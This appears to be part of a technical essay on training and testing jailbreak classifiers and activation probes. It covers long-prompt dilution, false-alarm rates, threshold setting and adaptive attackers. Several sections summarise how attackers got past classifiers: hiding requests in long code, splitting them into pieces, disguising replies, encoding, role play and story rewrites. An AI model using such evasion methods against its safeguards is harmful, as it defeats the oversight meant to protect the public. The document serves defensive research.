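| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
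| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest token, 20 scoring heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

On short attacks, the ordinary attention probe and the rolling-window version were within two percentage points of each other. A developer who tested only short prompts would have had little reason to prefer either, and might have deployed a probe that missed almost nine in ten attacks hidden in long prompts.

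New wording is unlikely to explain this failure. The long-prompt attacks began as short requests for help with cyberattacks, much like the ones the probes usually caught, and the researchers then added code around them. More variety of tone or language in the training data would not have helped the probes detect requests surrounded by code.

### Why averaging dilutes the signal

The plain linear probe computes

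$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j,$$

where $x_j$ contains the activations for token $j$, $w$ is the learned set of weights, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score 5, every ordinary token scores −1, and the probe flags anything above zero. In a 500-token prompt, the average is 1.4, so the probe catches the attack. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.999. A prompt containing no attack at all would score −1.

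Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the attack moves the average by little more than 0.001, and ordinary differences between harmless prompts would be far larger.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$f=\frac{\sum_j e^{q^{\top}y_j}\,v^{\top}y_j}{\sum_j e^{q^{\top}y_j}}.$$

Here $y_j$ is a processed version of the activations, $v$ produces a token's score and $q$ determines its weight. (The full probe adds up several such averages, called heads.) If the probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 200 harmful tokens receive 99% of the total weight in the 500-token prompt, and the probe's score is 4.9. Attention delays the dilution, but in the 900,000-token prompt the small weights of the ordinary tokens add up, so the same harmful tokens receive only 3% of the total weight and the score falls to −0.8.

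Taking the highest token score avoids dilution completely. In the example, the result is 5 regardless of prompt length. But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token with an unusually high score. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the false-positive rate would be 0.05% for 500-token prompts but 59% for 900,000-token ones. Real tokens aren't independent, but two of the designs that took the highest score flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless long prompts.

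As a compromise, the rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Distant code therefore can't dilute a harmful passage, and neighbouring tokens can partly offset a single odd token. Kramár and colleagues selected this version for their further experiments.

### Longer training data or a different probe

Training on long prompts also reduced the attention probe's misses, from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' fast memory all at once, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling window missed 3.0% without any long training prompts.

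So a classifier can sometimes handle a kind of input missing from its training data, but the researchers still had to know what was missing. They designed the new probes for long prompts and needed long test prompts to find out which designs worked. An automated search that produced some of the competing designs also scored its candidates on long prompts.

The right design also depends on the concept. McKenzie and colleagues tried a rolling-window probe for high-stakes situations and found it less consistent than probes that use the whole conversation. They think judging the stakes often requires context from every part of a conversation. A few words may be enough to recognize a request for attack code, but not to judge how serious a medical case is.

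Kramár and colleagues tested attacks that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several messages. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of them, three times its rate for short attacks, and the ordinary attention probe missed 36%. The training set contained only 41 such attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones. One older design missed 5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling-window probe also missed short attacks rewritten as stories more often than several other probes did. The researchers conclude that generalizing broadly requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

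### The same weakness in text classifiers

Classifiers that read text have trouble with length as well. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful passages inside harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers at lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. The share of harmful texts the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while their accuracy on harmless texts fell by only about one point.

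The size of the drop varied widely between models. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to 0.1%, partly because it often failed to give a usable answer at the longest length. The rate for gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges messages against a written policy, fell only from 84% to 69%.

To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues built long texts by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole text. Average detection fell from 85% to 68% on these texts, and from 76% to 25% on texts with harmless filler. Length alone therefore causes some of the loss, but dilution causes most of it. In six classifiers whose internals they examined, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest texts.

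Removing the filler raised average detection in those six classifiers from 48% to 70%. Shortening the input without keeping the harmful passage lowered it to 24%, so the improvement came from making the harmful passage a larger share of the input. A developer doesn't know in advance which passage to keep, but can split a long text into chunks and check each one. Chen and colleagues found that this improved average performance by 22% across five benchmarks when they adjusted the settings to the length of the text. But checking more chunks creates more chances for a false alarm, as does taking the highest token score.

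### A missing mechanism

These failures resemble the quadruped's. Its simulator had no sensor delay and no realistic motor, and Tan and colleagues found that random pushes during training could not make up for either omission. Likewise, no setting for tone or language turns a short question into a million-token prompt, or a needless refusal into a repeated answer. These gaps need other fixes, such as a better description for the generator, longer training examples or a different classifier.

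The rolling-window probe and the walking controller with only four inputs are both repairs that make real inputs look more like the training data. The probe averages ten tokens at a time, so it treats a long prompt as many short ones, and its training data contained plenty of short prompts.

The robot comparison fits missing kinds of conversation less well. The motor and the delay affected every step the robot took, whereas a high-stakes probe keeps about 95% of its gain when one kind of conversation is missing. The mechanisms missing from the robot's simulation were also easier to identify. Tan and colleagues measured the delay by sending a brief pulse to a motor and timing the reported movement. Developers have no comparable test for identifying every kind of conversation users will have.

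## False alarms on ordinary traffic and the use of real data

Ordinary traffic can reveal some kinds of conversation that a generator missed, because they may turn up as false alarms. Varying the style can also cause false alarms, because a rewrite that changes what a message asks for puts a wrong label in the training set.

### Rewrites that change the label

A careless paraphrase can remove the harm from a harmful message. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) notes that the malicious part of an unsafe prompt is often only a small fragment of it. Its method prompts language models to find the harmful words, replace them with others that keep the same intent, and reword the rest only lightly. The generator's safety training can also soften the text. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 were reluctant to write explicitly toxic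 text, or failed to, even with prompts designed to produce it. If developers label text softened in either way as "toxic" without checking it, they train the classifier to flag mild messages.

Sharma and colleagues had this problem with automated red teaming. Many of the machine-written attacks that seemed to succeed got replies that didn't answer the original question. Classifiers trained on all of these attacks refused too many harmless prompts. The researchers then filtered the attacks by comparing replies, much as they did for their test prompts.

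Human attackers also change what they ask for. When Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of their human testers' prompts on a model without safety training, it gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only about 16% of them. They think the testers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. A prompt written as an attack is therefore not always a good example of a harmful request.

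An invented example shows how a few bad rewrites can cause many false alarms. A developer makes $N$ rewrites of harmful requests, and a share $\rho$ of them turn into harmless messages of some kind $k$, such as questions about cleaning products. The training set also contains $M$ correctly labelled harmless messages of that kind. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, it learns

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid k)=\frac{\rho N}{\rho N+M}.$$

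With 100,000 rewrites, a 5% failure rate and 500 correctly labelled messages, the classifier learns that questions about cleaning products are harmful 91% of the time. With 50,000 correctly labelled messages, the figure falls to 9%. Adding harmless examples reduces the error, but the developer has to check the rewrites to eliminate the error.

Variation can also make harmless text look like an attack, and the right label then depends on the developer's policy. Wu and Wei label a harmless request inside a jailbreak template as harmless. Sharma and colleagues train their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, and instruct it to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. Under that rule, a message from a user inventing a secret language for a children's story counts as harmful, although the user would call the refusal a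 false alarm.

The "benign" examples that Sharma and colleagues left out of their chemical-weapons classifier were also near this line. To balance the generated attacks, their red-teaming process produced roughly as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as what sarin gas is and whether international law bans chemical weapons. The written rules permit very basic information about chemical weapons but forbid any discussion of how to produce the most dangerous chemicals. A generated conversation that starts with a permitted question can easily drift into forbidden material and still be labeled harmless. When the developers used the attacks and harmless questions, the two together generally made up less than 2% of the training data, but the harmless ones still added noise in preliminary experiments.

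### The false-alarm record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published false-alarm rates for several versions of its classifiers on Claude.ai, its public chatbot. The last column applies each rate to the earlier example of a million conversations with 100 attacks.

| Version | Subject | Result on real traffic | Conversations affected per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused | 440,000 |
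| Improved version, same rules | The same | About 1.74% false positives | 17,400 |
| Version with new rules | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more refusals | 3,800 |
| 2026 system | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% flagged | 500 |

The prototype's 44% was partly deliberate. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find out whether anyone could defeat a very strict system, so they favoured detection over convenience in both the design and the thresholds. For the improved version, they greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds, used more kinds of transformation and built the classifiers from a smaller model. It let through fewer attacks than the prototype on a sample of the old attack prompts, though those prompts weren't designed to defeat the improved version. Because they made several changes together, we can't tell how much the better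 training data contributed to the fall from 44% to 1.74%.

The chemical-weapons figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 points is only 19 extra refusals. Given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The chemical-weapons version also covers a narrower subject than the other versions.

Rates are much higher than that average for people who ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The chatbot refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. On multiple-choice chemistry questions, the false-positive rate was 1.50% for MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% for GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

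The GPQA result probably comes from the content of the questions rather than unusual wording, since exam questions are formal and carefully edited. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets at the same detection rate. This suggests that some of the errors come from a limited ability to interpret the chemistry, which more variety in tone wouldn't improve.

### What harmless categories add

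Examples generated from the list of permitted subjects help a classifier catch more attacks by allowing the developer to use a lower threshold. If the classifier gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, the developer has to set a high threshold to avoid flagging them, and attacks that score below it get through. Once the classifier has learned to give those questions low scores, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks with the same number of false alarms.

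Sharma and colleagues also used the list to correct specific mistakes. In preliminary experiments, they looked for subjects that an earlier classifier refused too often, added them to the permitted list, generated new examples and retrained. The resulting drop in false positives is one of the clearest cases of synthetic data reducing false alarms. The new examples added content as well as variety of wording, and the developers had to see the classifier's mistakes before they knew which subjects to add.

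### The 0.05% flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2026 system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on live traffic and records what it would have flagged without blocking anything. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic it ran on.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also report production figures for three earlier systems, including one with the original design of separate input and output classifiers:

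| System | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 0.036% |
| Probe that passes suspicious cases to a probe and classifier combined | 0.050% |

The original design had therefore already reached 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's advantages over them were lower cost and better resistance to attack.

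A stricter threshold probably explains much of the earlier drop from 0.38% to 0.073%. For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 0.5 percentage points more false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations and up to 5% on single-turn ones. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The classifiers' base models, the rules and the chatbots also changed between versions. The 0.05% figure shows that classifiers trained largely on synthetic text can raise very few alarms on real traffic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training data or its style.

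A flag rate also isn't quite a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged conversations may be real attacks. With $\pi$ as the share of conversations that are attacks,

$$\text{flag rate}=\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{FPR}\le\frac{\text{flag rate}}{1-\pi}.$$

When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate can be at most slightly higher than the flag rate. If the flag rate is low, a developer can therefore conclude that false alarms are rare without labelling any traffic. The same traffic gives no comparable limit on missed attacks.

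### Real examples in the training set

The most direct use of real data is to train on it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation system that OpenAI trained this way to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some of this content was extremely rare in real prompts, with self-harm in 0.04% of a sample and threatening hate in 0.017%.

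Before they had enough real examples, Markov and colleagues generated some with GPT-3, using a method much like style randomization. Their template for self-harm drew a random narrator, age, time of the event and type of text, set a writing level such as "average, some errors", and chose a word that had to appear. They labelled the results and used them to start the system. Later they generated twice as many examples as were in their labelled training set, and took each label from the prompt instead of checking the text. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. They suspect that noise in the synthetic data degraded the model, which by then had plenty of good labels to learn from.

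They also compared three training sets on real production traffic. The scores below are average precision. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores close to the share of harmful items. The model in the last column also used 100,000 unlabelled production messages in training. A second network was trained to distinguish public text from production text using the model's internal features, and the model was trained to produce features that made this difficult.

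| Labelled training data | Self-harm | Hate | Average of eight categories | Average with unlabelled traffic added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| The same plus 60,000 production | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The production examples raised the average more than three times as much as the synthetic ones, although there were fewer of them. Once the model could also learn from unlabelled real traffic, the synthetic examples added nothing on average. This is evidence against relying on synthetic data alone, but it dates from 2022, and the synthetic examples were aimed at known weaknesses rather than broad variety. Many came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filled with either a group of people or an object, to stop the classifier from treating any mention of a group as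 hateful. The production examples also came from the same traffic as the test data.

Some of the gap came from differences in the kind of text. Prompts in OpenAI's traffic were usually much longer than the public examples and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. Many of the public examples of hate were short tweets, and an earlier version of the classifier had learned to treat the "#" symbol as a sign of hate.

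Markov and colleagues found rare cases worth labelling through active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the next examples. They combined a random sample with high-scoring messages and messages the classifier was least sure about. In one experiment, about 40% of the messages chosen this way belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of messages chosen at random. This method finds attacks that the classifier confidently scores as harmless only if they happen to be in the random sample.

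Anthropic's systems show that a classifier can have a low false-alarm rate without training on production traffic. Sharma and colleagues got their real harmless examples from outside contractors rather than from production data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data more like production traffic could still improve their classifiers.

### Thresholds set on real conversations

Real logs may be even more useful for setting the threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals and a fifth that measures how improbable the text is. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to real users' prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model flagged more than 5% of prompts. One detector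 flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model.

Using real prompts to set the threshold brought the false-positive rate close to 5% again, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. These are the results for a linear probe, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak:

| Model that the probe reads | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
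|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A new threshold removes the extra false alarms but misses more attacks, because it doesn't improve how the classifier ranks messages. At a stricter target false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that read internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, even though their mean AUROC was as high as 0.96. Small changes in the threshold can also have large effects. One detector caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

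People wrote Dolly's prompts, so this experiment compares curated human text with real traffic. Machine-written text could do better or worse. The probe had also been trained on other Dolly prompts, which helps explain why Dolly scored so low. A developer who sets a threshold on text from the same generator that produced the training data has the same problem.

WildChat predicted the refusal rate on production traffic much better for Anthropic. The first two systems in the table of refusal rates had thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Both rates were below the target, by less than a factor of three.

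Even a perfectly representative log has to be large. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a guarantee for thresholds set on $m$ independent safe examples. If the developer aims for a false-positive rate of $q$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true rate is at most

$$q+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 1.9 percentage points, far too large for a target false alarm rate of 0.1%. A direct calculation for this one threshold gives a tighter range. Five of the 5,000 examples lie above the threshold, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.2%. With 100,000 examples, 100 lie above it, and the true rate is probably between about 0.08% and 0.12%.

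These calculations assume that future harmless messages come from the same distribution as the log. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which filters malicious and unwanted email, uses a method whose formal guarantee depends on a similar assumption. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on legitimate Enron emails, one classifier flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection, while a second flagged 0.6%. False alarms rose more in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which tests a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. The guardrail's threshold raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new legitimate tasks, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

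The size of the error depends on both the detector and the traffic, so a fixed safety margin wouldn't solve this. Biswas (2026, *Confidently Wrong*) set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. At those thresholds, the detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13%, respectively, of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. On harmless prompts from a jailbreak dataset, they flagged 1.3%, 16.6% and 19.6%, respectively, which reversed their ranking.

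### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold can also stop working on unchanged traffic if a model update changes the activations that a probe reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed across 16 updates of public language models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in their main comparisons, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

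The repair needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, scores them again with the updated model, and chooses a new threshold. In the first group of updates, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

An attacker who can add to the stored prompts can raise the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-alarm target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten harmful prompts with very high scores can raise it above nearly all attacks. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with such prompts, the probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Ordinary logs also contain some attacks, but these do much less damage when they are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the target is 0.1%, attacks make up at most a tenth of the conversations above the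 threshold.

Developers can also monitor a classifier's scores for signs that traffic has changed. The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) raises an alarm when the distribution of recent scores differs too much from that of an earlier sample. This monitor also needs real data, because its false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed production traffic unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

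### Traffic kept for testing

Developers can't fairly test a threshold on the same real conversations they used to set it, because they chose the threshold to give the desired result on those conversations. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring refusals on separate production traffic. A shadow deployment goes further by testing the classifier on conversations that took place after the developer finished it.

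Such tests measure only false alarms. Biswas gives an example of harmless messages hiding errors on attacks. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, one detector had a low average calibration error (the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequency of attacks) of 0.06. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.91, because the detector gave them, on average, only about a 9% probability of being attacks. It still caught 78% of them, but only because its threshold was 0.4%. The combined figure mostly reflected the harmless documents, and it would do so far more in real traffic.

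### Comparison with fitting a simulator to real trials

In robotics, SimOpt and BayRn use a few real trials to change the training distribution and then train a new policy. Setting a threshold on WildChat is a much smaller correction, because it changes one number after training and doesn't teach the classifier anything about the conversations it misjudges. Adding permitted subjects after seeing false alarms is closer to the robotics methods, because the mistakes change what the generator writes next. Markov and colleagues did something similar. They found weaknesses through testing, wrote synthetic examples to correct them, and retrained.

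Robots and classifiers need very different amounts of real data. A few trials can show that a robot keeps dropping the ball, but a developer needs tens of thousands of conversations to measure a false-positive rate near 0.1%. A popular chatbot receives that many harmless conversations very quickly. The comparison with robotics is weakest for attacks, which are much harder to collect. A real trial tests everything the robot has to do, whereas developers can use a log of ordinary traffic to correct the classifier's false alarms even if it contains almost none of the attacks the classifier was built to catch.

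## Attackers who respond to the classifier

Attackers change their messages in response to the classifier. When it blocks one version of a request, they try another, and they keep the versions that get through. A classifier that rarely misses a randomly chosen attack can therefore miss many of the attacks it receives. A robot trained to walk on a wet floor doesn't face this problem, because the floor's friction doesn't change in response to what the robot has learned.

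### The average and the worst case

Let $m(a,s)$ be the probability that a finished classifier misses a harmful request with attack structure $a$ and style $s$. Training on random versions, drawn from a distribution $p$, keeps the average miss rate low:

$$\bar m=\mathbb{E}_{(a,s)\sim p}\big[m(a,s)\big].$$

An attacker who can choose the version gets

$$m^*=\max_{(a,s)\in\mathcal{A}} m(a,s),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every version that the attacker can write and that still gets a useful answer. If training produces the worst of these versions with probability $p^*$, that version contributes $p^*m^*$ to the average, so

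$$m^*\le\frac{\bar m}{p^*}.$$

The argument is the same as for Chen and colleagues' bound on robot policies. If the worst version makes up one in a million training attacks, missing it every time raises the classifier's average miss rate by only 0.0001 percentage points. If the generator never writes that version, the average doesn't measure how often the classifier misses it. Randomizing style widens $p$ over $s$, but the attacker can still pick an $a$ that training didn't cover.

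Even an attacker who guesses blindly benefits from trying repeatedly. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of random versions of a request. If the tries were independent, at least one of $n$ would get through with probability $1-0.99^n$, which is 63% after 100 tries and 99% after 460. Real tries resemble one another, which slows the attacker down, but attackers also learn from each refusal. Once they find a version that works, they can often reuse it for other requests.

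A developer could train against the worst case directly, by minimizing

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{(a,s)\sim q}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(G(c,a,s)),\,y(c)\big)\Big].$$

An imagined opponent picks the distribution $q$ that hurts the classifier most, from a permitted set $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $p$, this is ordinary randomization. If it contains every distribution, the opponent can put all its weight on the single worst version. Muratore and colleagues describe a compromise from control theory, in which $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only distributions within a fixed distance of $p$ to keep the control policy from becoming too cautious. An overcautious classifier would flag nearly everything, so the developer also has to cap false alarms on ordinary traffic.

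### Opponents in robot training

Roboticists also train robots against opponents, in a method called adversarial domain randomization. In a 2017 version that Muratore and colleagues review, one program learns the task while a second learns to push the robot at chosen points on its body. The two train in turns, in a zero-sum game. A 2021 version lets the opponent alter what the robot senses, within fixed limits, to prepare it for deliberate interference after deployment. This version was tested only in simulation. Muratore and colleagues consider that such methods can produce exceptionally robust policies, but an unrestricted opponent can always make the task impossible. The engineer therefore has to tune the opponent's strength, and the results are sensitive to that choice.

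The closest equivalent for text is automated red teaming. It needs limits too, because a rewrite that removes the harm from a request shouldn't count as a successful attack.

However, a robot normally faces an opponent only during training. Engineers invent that opponent to prepare the robot for ordinary bumps and slips, so the opponent only has to be harsher than those. A classifier faces real opponents after training, and they can study the finished classifier and use techniques that the training opponent never used.

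Attackers need the chatbot to stay useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two disguises reduced accuracy on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. Because the two drops differed so much, the researchers expect that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### A bounty programme and a public demonstration

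The best evidence on adaptive attackers comes from paying people to attack. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bounty programme for their 2025 prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants knew how the system was designed. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. The test was ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

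The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained a universal jailbreak. Nine reports answered more than six questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No report answered more than five questions in full detail, and no participant answered more than six in full detail across all their reports.

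In many of the strongest reports, participants exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers. They reworded questions to sound harmless, or obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. Participants also earned their reward for answers with only half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far more than a commercial product could refuse.

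The researchers later replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to see what each layer of protection contributed. With only the chatbot's own safety training, 14% succeeded. Adding the classifier that checks prompts reduced this to 2%, and adding the one that checks replies reduced it to 0.5%. These percentages are averages over attacks aimed at the complete system, so they don't show what the same people would have done against a single classifier.

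In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the classifier covering chemical weapons to the public for a week, with eight levels of one question each. Anthropic counts 339 participants who answered at least one question, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

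Participants put in roughly as many hours in the public version as in the bounty programme, so effort alone probably doesn't explain the different outcome. An automatic grader told the public participants immediately whether an answer had passed, whereas most bounty participants got feedback once and could then resubmit. The public version also seems to have been less strict. The successful methods included encoding, role play and substituted words. One universal jailbreak is a tiny share of 300,000 chats, but it got detailed answers to all eight questions.

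### Judging replies together with prompts

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the design with separate classifiers for prompts and replies. Attackers could get a harmful request past the prompt classifier by breaking it into pieces that looked harmless. They could also get the answer past the reply classifier by having the chatbot disguise it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which processes the reply as it appears, together with the prompt.

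Paid attackers tested four successive systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The last column shows how many attacks got answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 4 |
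| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 1 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0 |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0 |

The final system's rate is about a quarter of the first one's, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If both systems had been equally weak, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together provide better evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. That is less than half the original rate, and chance alone would produce so few only about one time in 22. The protected chatbots also differed, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

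Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the third system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme finds the worst attack that its participants can discover under its rules, and worse ones may exist.

Seeing the prompt helps the classifier because the same reply can be harmless after one prompt and harmful after another. Training on more styles can't supply this missing context, just as it can't for the question "How much would be enough?" Reading the reply also helps with requests split into pieces, since the chatbot often combines the pieces when it begins to answer.

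The researchers built the exchange classifier by letting their existing prompt classifier read the replies too, with no special training, so the improvement didn't come from new kinds of training data. Some of it may have come from using a larger model than the earlier reply classifier. The new arrangement used about 50% more computing power.

Memory gives robot policies a similar advantage, as it did for OpenAI's block-turning hand. Muratore and colleagues also mention a two-legged robot whose designers considered varied terrain and a network with memory pivotal to its transfer from simulation. But a robot's history isn't designed to mislead it, whereas an attacker writes half of the conversation and can fill it with misleading context. More context therefore gives the classifier more evidence but also gives the attacker more opportunity to deceive it.

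### Independent tests of complete systems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a similar conclusion about systems from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time for one model as for another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the time as rising from minutes to several hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT at the time.

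Protection also varies widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of four leading models on the same test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. The tests cover whole systems, including the chatbot's own safety training, so they can't show what any classifier's training data contributed. However, they suggest the cost of the cheapest successful attack is a more useful measure than the average miss rate.

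### Gemini's probes against rewritten attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack detectors on plain requests, on the same sort of requests altered with published jailbreaks, and on requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. A further model checked that the rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers. The table sets the miss rates beside the false-alarm rates on ordinary coding prompts and on harmless questions about security:

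| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Same probe, highest token at test time | 0.5% | 12.8% | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest token at test time | 1.9% | 17.5% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
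| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe missed fewer published jailbreaks than plain attacks, perhaps because the jailbreak wording is a warning sign. But it missed rewritten attacks more than 17 times as often as published jailbreaks. A developer who tested only with published techniques would have judged the probe very robust.

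The fourth detector missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it may miss few attacks simply because it flags so much. The second row is more encouraging because changing how the selected probe combined its scores nearly halved its misses on rewritten attacks without raising false alarms on ordinary prompts. But the change also nearly doubled the number of harmless security questions the probe flagged.

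In the test that Kramár and colleagues call adaptive red teaming, the model rewrote each attack in the final set once, without feedback, so the attacks didn't adapt to the probe. An earlier version revised its attacks in response to feedback, but the researchers dropped it because it was not significantly better. A more persistent attacker might still do better, and the researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

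People are still better than automated methods at adapting attacks to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of defences and scenarios, while human attackers as a group succeeded every time. The paper also warns that small, fixed test sets can be misleading.

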